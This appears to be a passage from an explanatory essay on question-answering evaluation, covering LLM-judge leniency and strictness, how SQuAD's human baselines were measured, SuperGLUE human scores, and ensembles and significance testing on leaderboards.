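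Only one of the two human annotators labelled each answer, though they could discuss doubtful cases. Some kinds of answer are rare in the sample, and the perfect correlation for dates is based on 16 answers to two questions.

Qwen's judgements agreed least with the human labels on job titles, with a correlation of 0.35 over 72 answers. One question asks which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, and the reference is "actor". A model replied "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human labeller rejected and Qwen accepted. Qwen also accepted "hip hop artist" where the reference lists a wrestler, actor and hip hop musician. A wordy model can easily hedge by giving a long list, which a lenient judge will tend to accept.

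Other studies have found error rates of roughly 7 to 12 per cent, and in several of them nearly all the errors were rejections of correct answers. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, checked 200 verdicts on short factual answers. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93 per cent, and 13 of its 14 errors were wrong rejections, such as rejecting "1776" where the reference gave the full date. In *LazyMem* (2026), 293 of 294 judge errors on LoCoMo were also wrong rejections. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge wrongly rejected 10.8 per cent of all answers to legal questions and wrongly accepted 0.9 per cent.

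Other judges tend to be too lenient. In *RUMBA* (2026), a linguist sorted the mistakes that two judges made on the same Russian benchmark. About 64 per cent of the relevant errors by one judge, POLLUX, were too strict, while 77 per cent of those by DeepSeek-R1 were too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), which covers mathematics and general reasoning, 60 to 65 per cent of the errors by the best small judges were wrong answers marked correct. Scores depend on the choice of LLM judge, so results from papers that use different judges are not strictly comparable.

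A judge might also favour its own answers. Ho and colleagues looked for cases where a model accepted its own answer and all six other judges rejected it. These made up 5.8 per cent of the failed exact matches for Llama 3.1 8B and under 1 per cent for the three other models they tested. From this they concluded that there was no self-preference. But the Llama 3.1 8B figure may show favouritism, or only that a small model is an unreliable judge of any model's answers, and the test can't separate the two.

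In medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates self-preference from a judge's general leniency and from the quality of the answers. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give that answer. Unlike Ho and colleagues, the paper treats self-preference as a real bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does too, and found that the bias varied with the style of the response and with the data used in the judge's later training.

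The difference in task may explain much of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues point out that in extractive question answering the judge sees the reference answer, which leaves little room for subjective judgment. There is far more room for it when the judge ranks long answers. On SQuAD, self-preference is therefore probably a smaller problem than leniency or strictness.

### Whether a judge changes the order or only the level

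In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5, acting as a judge, gave higher scores than F1 but kept the conditions in the same order. They asked five commercial models 50 questions about research papers. Each model received either eleven papers in full or three retrieved paragraphs, which the researchers laid out in two different ways. The judge could give half marks.

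Their own numbers only partly support this. The table compares scores out of 100 for the full papers and the better of the two retrieval layouts.

| Model | F1, full papers | F1, retrieval | Judge, full papers | Judge, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.8 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.2 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
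| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3 | 49.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score higher with retrieval under F1 but higher with the full papers under the judge. Some of these margins are tiny, since with 50 questions, Sonnet's one-point difference under the judge equals half a mark on a single question. On the full papers, the five models rank in the same order under both metrics, and each scores 10 to 15 points higher under the judge.

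Other comparisons among similar systems also give similar results under either method. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured how much worse models do when they receive a question in pieces over several turns. The average loss was 4.1 points under F1 and 3.8 under a judge, and the two measures correlated at 0.94 or higher across the individual set-ups. In *LazyMem*, the top two methods kept their ranks after the researchers corrected the judge's errors.

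Each comparison in these studies is between prompted language models, or between one model's results under different conditions. The answers are similar in style, so string matching lowers their scores by similar amounts. The ranking is more likely to change when styles differ, as Mixtral's and the Gemma models' did in Ho and colleagues' test. In an older result consistent with this, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) ranked five systems by string matching and by human judgement. The two rankings were identical on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions the system that came last by string matching came third by human judgement.

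Chen and colleagues warn that a lenient judge prompt can reverse the ranking of methods on questions about conversations, so they used a strict one.

### Judging only one side leniently

A fine-tuned encoder and a chat model answer in very different styles, so a comparison between them is the most sensitive to the scoring method. Kamalloo and colleagues' data show how much it would distort the result to score the encoder by EM, as its developers did, but judge the chat model's answers by meaning because EM is unfair to them.

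One study compared InstructGPT with ten systems trained to search Wikipedia and write or extract a short answer. Of those ten, EMDR² had the highest exact-match (EM) score. Two people labelled all the answers without knowing which system produced them, and a third settled the 13.6 per cent of cases where they disagreed. The labellers could accept correct answers missing from the references. For example, when a question asked for an old name of Beijing, they could accept "Jicheng" although the reference was "Peking".

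| Scoring method | InstructGPT, zero-shot | EMDR² | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM for both | 12.6 | 53.2 | EMDR² by 40.6 |
| Human judgement for both | 71.4 | 73.1 | EMDR² by 1.7 |
| InstructGPT as judge for both | 77.1 | 68.4 | InstructGPT by 8.7 |
| Human judgement for InstructGPT, EM for EMDR² | 71.4 | 53.2 | InstructGPT by 18.2 |

When people judge the answers from both systems, InstructGPT and EMDR² are nearly tied, five questions apart out of 301. If people judge only InstructGPT's answers and string matching scores EMDR²'s, InstructGPT leads by 18 points. This gap appears even if every human judgement is correct, because EMDR² also gave many correct answers that did not match a reference.

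The third row shows a separate problem. Even with the same judge for both, InstructGPT's score was too high because the judge accepted its long answers too readily. People found 86 of InstructGPT's answers wrong, and 47 of these contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted nine. Later judges are stronger, and a supplied passage narrows the range of possible answers, so the error should be smaller on SQuAD. Kamalloo and colleagues say that learned matchers work well in reading comprehension.

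Sekharan and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 8B leads Gemini 3.1 Pro on EM by 428 questions out of 10,000. On the answerable questions, Gemini missed an exact match about 770 times and Llama 309 times. If a judge reviewed both models' misses and accepted the same share of each, that share would have to be about 93 per cent for Gemini to catch up. If the judge reviewed only Gemini's misses, 56 per cent would be enough, which is close to the 55 per cent of non-matching SQuAD answers that Bulian and colleagues' raters accepted.

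Judging both models would most likely give a result between these cases. During training, Llama learned how SQuAD marks answers, so real mistakes may make up a larger share of its remaining misses than of Gemini's. If a judge accepted 70 per cent of Gemini's misses and 20 per cent of Llama's, Gemini would finish about half a point ahead. Those percentages are illustrative, and some of the misses must be abstentions, which no judge could accept.

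## How the human row is produced and what beating it means

The claim that models beat people on SQuAD is based on one row of the leaderboard, labelled "Human performance". It shows how closely paid crowdworkers' answers matched the reference answers. Stanford used different procedures to measure this for SQuAD 1.x and SQuAD 2.0, and other researchers who tested people on SQuAD got scores as much as 14 points apart.

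### How Stanford tested people

Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance on the original SQuAD from answers they already had. Each development and test question had at least three answers. They treated the second as the human prediction and scored it against the others, which gave 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set.

A worker who had not written the question gave this second answer. The researchers suggested a pace of five questions every two minutes, or 24 seconds each. At nine dollars an hour, this comes to six cents an answer.

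For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired additional workers to answer every development and test question, partly to confirm that the dataset was clean. Each worker saw a whole article with its answerable and unanswerable questions shuffled together, and knew to expect both kinds in every paragraph. Workers were paid $10.50 an hour and had about a minute per question. The researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and chose the final answer by majority vote. They broke ties by preferring a marked span to "no answer" and a shorter span to a longer one. The final answers scored 86.9 EM and 89.5 F1 on the test set.

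| | SQuAD 1.x | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The "human" answer to a question | One worker's answer | Majority vote over 4.8 answers on average |
| Suggested time per answer | 24 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Pay per hour | $9.00 | $10.50 |
| Cost of the human answer to one question | $0.06 | about $0.84 |

The human row on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore an ensemble, although the leaderboard does not label it as one. Voting removes many individual mistakes. If five readers each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time whether a passage answers a question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. The real gain must be smaller, because people often make the same mistake, such as choosing the wrong answer that a question writer planted.

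A single model that scores above the human row on SQuAD 2.0 has outscored the combined answers of a small group of workers, and one worker alone would probably have scored lower. On SQuAD 1.x, a system only has to outscore one worker at a time. Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this earlier method probably underestimates human accuracy.

### Five human scores for SQuAD 1.x

Papers about SQuAD 1.x give at least five different F1 scores for people:

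| Human F1 | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7 | Four English speakers | 1,000 from the development set |
| 86.8 | One crowdworker per question | Test set, version 1.0 |
| 90.5 | One crowdworker per question | Development set, version 1.0 |
| 91.2 | One crowdworker per question | Test set, version 1.1 |
| 95.1 | Researchers, after 500 practice questions | About 1,000 from the development set |

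The 2016 SQuAD paper reports human F1 scores of 86.8 on the test set and 90.5 on the development set, and the researchers obtained both in the same way. The test questions were probably no harder, because the paper's own statistical model scored 51.0 F1 on both sets. The 3.7-point difference therefore more likely comes from the human answers, for instance from less careful work on the test set.

The SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard gives a human score of 91.2, as does the 2018 paper on SQuAD 2.0. In that paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues attribute the score to the 2016 method, but neither paper explains why it rose from 86.8. The questions do not seem to have become easier between versions 1.0 and 1.1, since the 2016 paper reports that a neural system scored about the same on both. The new score is also close to the old one for the development set. Stanford may have replaced or rescored some poor human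 answers to the test questions, but this is a guess.

The lowest score comes from Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, a benchmark of questions about CNN news articles. To compare its difficulty with SQuAD's, they gave the same four people 1,000 questions from each benchmark. On SQuAD, the four scored 65.0 EM and 80.7 F1. Trischler and colleagues mention no practice round, and they scored the answers against the second group of crowdworkers' responses. If this gave fewer references per question than the official scoring uses, it would also lower the score.

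They compare this result with 90.5, which they give as Stanford's measurement without noting that it is the development-set score. The choice of human score mattered to their argument because the best published system then had an F1 of 77.8, which was 2.9 points behind the four readers but 9.0 behind the crowdworkers' test score and 12.7 behind their development score. Trischler and colleagues concluded that machines were quickly approaching people on SQuAD and that the field needed harder benchmarks.

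Whether later systems beat humans also depends on which human score is used. A BERT-Large baseline scored 92.7 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set, which is 1.5 points above the leaderboard's human row and 2.4 points below the best human score in the table. An older system, BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, scored 85.9, which is well above the score of Trischler and colleagues' four readers but below all the other human scores.

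### Agreement on where an answer starts and ends

The people in these tests could presumably all find a fact in a Wikipedia paragraph. Much of the gap between their scores and 100 comes from differences in which words they highlighted, since the disagreements Rajpurkar and colleagues saw were mostly about inessential phrases.

The scores support this. On the SQuAD 1.1 test set, people scored 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1, so they failed to match a reference answer exactly on 17.7 per cent of the questions but averaged about 0.5 F1 on those. An answer that gave the wrong fact would usually score close to zero. If every miss were either entirely wrong or a near match worth 0.67, like "monsoon trough" for "movement of the monsoon trough", about three quarters of the misses would be near matches.

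Rajpurkar and colleagues also broke down the human F1 by type of answer on the development set:

| Type of answer | Example | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Thomas Coke | 95.4 |
| Location | Germany | 94.1 |
| Date | 19 October 1512 | 93.9 |
| Common noun phrase | property damage | 88.3 |
| Clause | to avoid trivialization | 84.5 |
| Verb phrase | returned to Earth | 82.4 |

People agree most on names and dates, which have clear boundaries, and least on clauses and verb phrases, which a reader can extend or shorten without changing the meaning. This does not seem to be because questions with long answers are harder to understand. The researchers measured difficulty separately by counting the changes needed to turn the grammatical structure of the question into that of the sentence with the answer. As this number grew, their statistical model scored lower, while human scores stayed level.

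Trischler and colleagues found the same problem on NewsQA, where people scored only 46.5 EM and 69.4 F1. They give the example of "1996" and "in 1996", which are equally good answers but don't match exactly. They put the F1 for this pair at 0.5, although SQuAD's formula gives 0.67.

On SQuAD 2.0, human readers lose points over span boundaries, and also when they answer a question labelled unanswerable or abstain on an answerable one. The latter are often reading errors, but some are labelling errors, since 7 of the 100 "unanswerable" questions that the researchers checked did have an answer. If that rate holds for the test set, such questions make up about 3.4 per cent of it, and a reader who answers them correctly gets no credit. This could account for up to a third of the 10.5 points between the human F1 and 100.

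### One reference fewer

In SQuAD 1.x, the human answer was one of the references, so the researchers had to remove it from the reference set before scoring it. If a question has *n* references, a model's answer is compared with all *n*, but the human answer is compared with only the other *n* − 1.

Suppose two workers marked "monsoon trough" and a third marked "movement of the monsoon trough". A model that gives the longer phrase matches the third reference and scores 1 on both EM and F1. If the third worker is the person being tested, only the two shorter references remain, so the same answer scores 0 on EM and 0.67 on F1.

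In *MeeQA*, Apel, Braude and colleagues (2023) state that this asymmetry makes SQuAD's human and model scores not comparable. Their benchmark consists of questions that people asked in real meetings, with answers marked in the transcripts. To correct for the missing reference, they score a model against every set of *n* − 1 references and average the results. In the example above, the model's longer phrase scores 0.67 against the two short references and 1 against each of the other two pairs, for an average of 0.89. They took this method from QuAC and a similar benchmark, CoQA.

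Models still beat people on MeeQA after the correction, but only on some of the questions. These are F1 scores on its test set, where both versions of the model are based on the encoder ALBERT:

| | Questions with an answer | Questions without an answer | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.3 | 88.6 | 68.3 |
| ALBERT, standard training | 75.0 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| ALBERT, trained to detect missing answers | 74.1 | 84.4 | 75.5 |

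People were better than the models at recognizing unanswered questions, but the models were better at marking the same stretch of transcript as another annotator. Matching another annotator is difficult when the average answer has 31 words, compared with about three in SQuAD. Annotators often disagreed about which words belonged to an answer, and their word-by-word agreement was 0.555 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

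None of these papers includes a corrected human row for SQuAD 1.1, so the size of the effect there is unclear. It could matter for systems that beat the human row by a point or less. The SQuAD 2.0 row probably does not have this handicap, because the additional workers' answers were separate from the original references.

### What practised readers score

Miller and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers were a strong human baseline, because the workers do not know how long a typical SQuAD answer is and get no feedback on their performance. The graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on the four-person team took the test themselves. Each answered 500 practice questions from the training set and compared the answers with the references. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set, using the crowdworkers' interface and instructions, and scored 95.1 F1.

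This score matched the hidden-test score of XLNet, the best system in their study, and was 3.9 points above the leaderboard's human row. Adults can't have learned to read much better from five hundred practice questions, so part of the gain must come from learning how SQuAD marks answers. The rest may come from the readers, who were more educated than the average crowdworker and had more reason to care about the result. Their answers were also scored against the full set of references, while the human row was scored with one missing.

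The human score was a control in a larger experiment. For years, researchers had submitted systems to the same SQuAD test set and built on whatever scored well. This can lead to adaptive overfitting, in which scores rise because the methods increasingly suit that set of questions. Miller and colleagues tested for it by making a new set of questions in the same way as the original. They used Stanford's code, the same list of Wikipedia articles and text from around the date of SQuAD's release, and gave crowdworkers the same instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. They also made three sets from other kinds of text, with passages of matching length.

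The researchers ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard, unchanged, on all four sets. People answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

| New test set | Questions | Average loss of F1, systems | Loss of F1, people | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 92.4 |
| *New York Times* articles | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 95.0 |
| Reddit posts | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 92.2 |
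| Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 92.1 |

On the new Wikipedia questions there was no sign of adaptive overfitting. The old and new scores lie almost exactly on a straight line, whereas the newest and highest-ranked systems should have lost the most if years of reuse had inflated the old scores. XLNet was first on both sets, with 95.1 on the old and 92.3 on the new, and an early system, AllenNLP's version of BiDAF, went from 77.2 to 76.5. Scores on the public development set also agreed closely with those on the hidden test set, except for three systems whose developers had trained them on the development set.

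The other sets show a weakness that doesn't appear on the SQuAD leaderboard. XLNet tied with people on SQuAD, but on Amazon reviews it scored 81.7 and people scored 92.1. XLNet fell to fifth place there, so a variant called XLNet-123, which scored 85.7, is a fairer comparison. People still led it by 6.4 points.

Harder questions or worse references do not explain the systems' losses on product reviews, because they would have lowered human scores about as much, and people lost only 3.0 points. Miller and colleagues found that the mix of answer types predicted a loss of two or three points on Reddit, where the systems lost 14. Differences in sentence structure predicted 1.9. When the researchers removed bad questions and answers from the Amazon set by hand, the systems' average score changed by less than 0.1.

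The study had few human readers, and they had also designed it. The systems were encoders from 2020 or earlier, mostly trained on SQuAD alone. The best of several systems trained on more datasets did better on Reddit and Amazon than any SQuAD-only system, but still worse than people. The experiment therefore shows that in 2020, systems that matched people on SQuAD could still do worse than people on other text. It does not measure how today's large models compare with people.

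### The same problems on other benchmarks

SQuAD's human row is better documented than many others. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores on SQuAD and on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. At the time, the best systems beat people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and ranked above them overall.

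On most of these tasks, people and systems answered different sets of questions. Systems answered the whole test set, while people often answered a sample of as few as 100 questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, 100 questions is 3 per cent of the test set. A score from so few questions is imprecise, so the last column of the table gives the usual 95 per cent margin of error for the human score, calculated from the number of questions alone.

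| Task | Questions people answered | Human score | Best leading system | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions on a passage | 100 | 89.0 | 92.4 | ±6.1 |
| CB: whether a writer is committed to a claim | 100 | 95.8 | 98.6 | ±3.9 |
| RTE: whether one text follows from another | 500 | 93.6 | 96.0 | ±2.1 |
| WiC: whether a word has the same sense twice | 300 | 80.0 | 77.7 | ±4.5 |

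The difference between people and the best system exceeds the margin of error only on RTE, and only slightly. People scored higher than the best system on only one task in the table, WiC, and that lead is within the margin of error.

The human scores on SuperGLUE also come from different methods. Most are based on a majority vote, but the WiC score is an average of individual annotators' scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, to $23.75 on six other tasks. No rate has been published for MultiRC, another reading task. There is only thin evidence for Declerck and colleagues' suggestion that low pay may explain some of the weak human scores. People lost to models on three of the six best-paid tasks and three of the other four, and the tasks differ in much more than pay.

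Declerck and colleagues also found wrong labels in the test data. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". In a question about what changes the motion of a moving object, "Mass of the object" is labelled true and "The object's mass" is labelled false. A careful reader loses points on such questions, while a system may pick up regularities in the training data that lead it to the official answer. They looked for errors only in tasks where people had done suspiciously badly, so their examples do not show how common such errors are.

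Some of these criticisms don't apply to SQuAD, where the official human row covers the whole test set and Stanford published the pay and suggested time. Declerck and colleagues still object that the SQuAD 1.1 row depends on an arbitrary worker, and they count SQuAD's pay among the low and mediocre wages. They conclude that nobody had shown that language models were superhuman, or that they weren't.

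Changing the test conditions alone can decide whether a model beats people, as *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed with questions about images. In the study, 120 people each answered some of 960 questions from ten benchmarks under four conditions. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person wanted, and the question came either before or after the image.

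| Image shown | Question shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7 |
| As long as the person wants | After the image | 75.8 |
| As long as the person wants | Before the image | 81.0 |

Of the 20 models that they tested on the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition and six in the last. Human accuracy also fell by 16 to 21 points when the researchers replaced two answer options with the original two to five. Even the generous conditions understated what people can do on some benchmarks. On V*, which asks about small details in large images, Kang and colleagues measured human accuracy of at most 60.6 per cent, compared with a published human score of 98.95 per cent, probably in part because their participants could not zoom in.

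These numbers do not transfer to text, where a reader can go back over the passage. But Stanford also suggested different times for the two versions of SQuAD, 24 seconds and a full minute, and nobody knows how much of the difference between the human rows comes from that.

### Why keep a human row, and what it should report

Some of the best uses of human scores are in interpreting system scores, rather than deciding whether a system beats people. Miller and colleagues needed a human score to show that their new questions were not simply harder, and Jia and Liang needed one to show that their misleading sentences confused systems much more than people. On a benchmark with noisy references, a human score gives a rough idea of how high a good reader can expect to score, so an F1 of 93 is not mistaken for seven points short of what is possible. According to Kang and colleagues, the published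 human scores in their field served only to show that people could do the tasks.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to treating the human score as the goal. They argue that testing a model alone against a person alone encourages developers to replace people, and that researchers should more often measure what a person and a model achieve together. A reading benchmark might measure how quickly and accurately someone finds an answer with a model's help, and whether they notice when the model is wrong. They would keep standalone tests as an inexpensive first stage, so they object to how people interpret the human row rather than to its inclusion.

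The human row is useful only if readers know how researchers produced it. Kang and colleagues checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues recommend reporting the conditions, the number of people per question and how much those people agreed.

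McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. They consider many of its requirements suitable for other fields. A report that includes a human baseline should describe:

- who the people were and how the researchers recruited them;
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's;
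- how the researchers got them to perform at their best.

A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2025) on the common failing of claiming that a model scores above the human average without defining how expert those humans are.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and models the same tasks, instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. It also recommends that the people be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

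None of the human scores for SQuAD 1.x meets both conditions. Stanford's crowdworkers and Miller and colleagues' researchers were not representative samples. A representative sample shows how a typical educated adult does on the test, while a practised one comes closer to showing how high a person can score.

The rule about equal conditions also suggests comparing different systems with different human scores. A chat model given a zero-shot prompt is in much the same position as a crowdworker who has never seen SQuAD. A fine-tuned encoder has seen 87,599 training questions with their answers on SQuAD 1.1. The nearest human equivalent is a reader who has practised on 500 of them, but the leaderboard has no human score for such readers.

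## How ensembles and small margins decide the top of the table

The human score on SQuAD 2.0 comes from a vote among several workers, and about half of the systems that outscore it combine several models in a similar way. On Stanford's May 2024 leaderboard, all fourteen entries in ranks 1 to 10 are ensembles. The best single model, YITU's Answer Dependent Classify, ranks eleventh. It has 78 fewer exact matches on the 8,862 test questions than IE-Net, the first-place ensemble.

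### How several models give one answer

In a vote, each model names its best span and the most common span wins. A vote ignores how sure each model was, while an average of the models' probabilities takes this into account. Suppose three models assign these probabilities to two spans:

| Span | Model A | Model B | Model C | Votes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| monsoon trough | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.48 |
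| movement of the monsoon trough | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.43 |

The longer span wins the vote, but the shorter one has the higher average because model A strongly prefers it.

*BERT* (2018), which introduced Google's encoder of that name, scores a span by adding separate scores for its start and its end. An ensemble can therefore average the start scores and the end scores separately before combining them, which can produce a span that no member chose. Suppose the passage contains "movement of the monsoon trough in summer". Model A gives "movement" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and "trough" 0.6 as the last. Model B gives "monsoon" 0.6 as the first word and "summer" 0.9 as the last. If each model puts its remaining probability on the other's choice, "movement" and "summer" both average 0.65, and the ensemble returns all seven words. Google's *ALBERT* (2019) instead averaged the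 scores of whole spans for its SQuAD ensemble.

On SQuAD 2.0, the ensemble also needs a rule for abstaining when the passage doesn't answer the question. *BERT* treats abstaining as a span at a marker before the text, and answers only if the best real span outscores it by more than a threshold. The ALBERT ensemble averages its members' scores for "unanswerable" as it does their span scores.

Other teams train a verifier to judge whether the passage answers the question. The verifier can be a second network or an extra output on the same one. *When to Fold'em* (2021) describes using an extra output in its reimplementation of part of Retro-Reader, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. One output layer predicts whether the question has an answer, another marks the start and end of that answer, and training minimises the average of their errors.

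The leaderboard gives mixed evidence on how much a verifier adds. Retro-Reader's single model on ALBERT has the same EM as Google's plain ALBERT, 88.107, and an F1 half a point higher. Senseforth's single ALBERT with a verifier has a slightly lower F1 than the plain model.

### Why combining helps less than it could

If three models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is

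0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If the models made mistakes independently, the vote would cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. As with the crowdworkers' vote, the real gain is smaller because the models share mistakes. They learn from the same training questions, and some reference answers are wrong or oddly worded.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, obtained data from SQuAD's creators on how often each pair of SQuAD 2.0 submissions was both right or both wrong on a question. They used these data to fit a formula for the expected agreement between two systems. For one system with an EM of 90.7 and another 0.56 points better, the formula gives 96.5 per cent agreement, compared with about 84 per cent if their mistakes were independent. At 96.5 per cent, each system also gets wrong about four fifths of the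 questions the other gets wrong.

The next table shows how shared errors affect a vote among three models that are each 90 per cent accurate. It assumes that all three get a shared set of questions wrong and that their other mistakes are independent.

| Share of each model's errors common to all three | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| None, apart from chance | 97.2 |
| Half | 94.2 |
| Four fifths | 91.9 |
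| All | 90.0 |

Teams therefore try to combine models that differ from one another. Google's BERT ensemble for SQuAD 1.1 combines seven systems that started from different pretraining checkpoints (saved stages of training) and used different random seeds. For ALBERT, Google picked the members by development-set score from a pool of 6 to 17 candidates, depending on the benchmark.

### What ensembles gained on SQuAD

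Several teams submitted the same system both as a single model and as an ensemble. The last column shows the ensemble's net reduction in inexact answers, as a percentage of the single model's total.

| System | Single model, EM / F1 | Ensemble, EM / F1 | Gain in F1 | Inexact answers eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, SQuAD 1.1 | 68.0 / 77.3 | 73.7 / 81.5 | 4.2 | 18% |
| r-net+, SQuAD 1.1 | 79.9 / 86.5 | 82.7 / 88.5 | 2.0 | 14% |
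| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 85.1 / 91.8 | 87.4 / 93.2 | 1.3 | 16% |
| BERT + DAE + AoA, SQuAD 2.0 | 85.9 / 88.6 | 87.1 / 89.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| ALBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 88.1 / 90.9 | 89.7 / 92.2 | 1.3 | 14% |
| RoBERTa-Large, SQuAD 2.0 | 85.2 / 88.4 | 85.9 / 88.8 | 0.4 | 5% |

If three models were each 90 per cent accurate and made independent errors, a majority vote would eliminate 72 per cent of the errors. These ensembles eliminated 5 to 18 per cent. The early systems gained the most points because they had more errors to correct.

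Choosing ALBERT's ensemble members by their development-set scores could have inflated the ensemble's gain on that set, but the gain was 1.2 points of F1 there and 1.3 on the hidden test set. Combining seven models added about one point to BERT's F1, more than extra training data did. Google first trained some versions of BERT on TriviaQA, which added 0.2 points to the single model's development F1 and 0.4 to the ensemble's.

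An ensemble can score below a single well-trained model. *Ensemble ALBERT on SQuAD 2.0* (2021), a report on a smaller project, tried three ways of combining models and reached an F1 of 89.7 on its development set. Google reports 90.2 for a single ALBERT, though the two sets of questions may differ. The project truncated its input texts to fit in GPU memory.

Improving how a single model is trained can raise its score more than ensembling does. In July 2019, Facebook's AI lab and the University of Washington submitted two single models, "Original BERT Large Cased" and "Tuned BERT Large Cased". On SQuAD 2.0, the original scored 83.3 F1 and the tuned model 85.9, a gain twice as large as ALBERT's from ensembling.

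A single model built on a newer encoder often matched the best older ensemble. BERT's single model had a slightly higher F1 on SQuAD 1.1 than nlnet, the leading ensemble at the time, and ALBERT's single model also slightly beat the leading ensemble on SQuAD 2.0 in September 2019. The top seven entries on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard are now all single models, and the best ensemble, BERT's from October 2018, ranks eighth. Teams probably stopped building ensembles for SQuAD 1.1 once SQuAD 2.0 became the harder and more prestigious test.

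### How large a lead has to be

A test set is a sample of the questions that crowdworkers could have written, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a system that gets a share *p* of *N* questions exactly right, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / N)

With *p* at 0.9 and *N* at 8,862, the margin is 0.6 points of EM, or about 55 questions. Miller and colleagues found a similar margin for F1, ±0.6 on average, on their new test of 7,938 Wikipedia questions. On that test, XLNet-123 fell from second place to fourth, and Jenga from 62nd to 71st.

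If two systems had answered different samples of questions, the leader at the top of the SQuAD 2.0 table would need about 77 more exact matches for the difference to be statistically significant. They answered the same questions, however, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two systems on the same items, uses only the questions on which exactly one of them is right. If the first system alone is right on *b* questions and the second alone on *c*, the test computes

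χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if the result is above 3.84.

IE-Net answers six more questions correctly than the runner-up, FPNet. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 300 questions, roughly the number that Card and colleagues' formula predicts near the top of the table. IE-Net would then be right on 153 of these and FPNet on 147, so χ² would be 36 / 300, or 0.12, and the lead would not be significant. A significant lead would have to be about 34 questions, or 0.4 points of EM.

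| Entry | Rank | Exact matches fewer than IE-Net |
|---|---|---|
| FPNet (ensemble) | 2 | 6 |
| IE-NetV2 (ensemble) | 3 | 7 |
| SA-Net on Albert (ensemble) | 4 | 19 |
| Retro-Reader (ensemble) | 5 | 32 |
| TransNets + SFVerifier + SFEnsembler (ensemble) | 6 | 40 |
| Retro-Reader on ALBERT (ensemble) | 10 | 73 |
| Answer Dependent Classify (single model) | 11 | 78 |

By this estimate, IE-Net has a significant lead over the best single model but not over any of the six entries ranked second to fifth. The estimate is rough because the formula comes from only 14 comparisons, and two systems from the same team probably agree more often than the formula predicts.

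Card and colleagues also calculated how much better a new system must be for a comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. To beat the best SQuAD 2.0 system of May 2020 by that margin, a new system would have to score 0.56 EM points higher, or answer about 50 more questions correctly. They then compared each of 143 submissions with the best earlier one. Only 17 were significantly better on the test set, and the vast majority were significantly worse.

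A team can't run the paired test on the hidden questions because Stanford keeps the other systems' answers private. It can use the development set instead, where Card and colleagues found that differences between systems predicted those on the test set almost perfectly.

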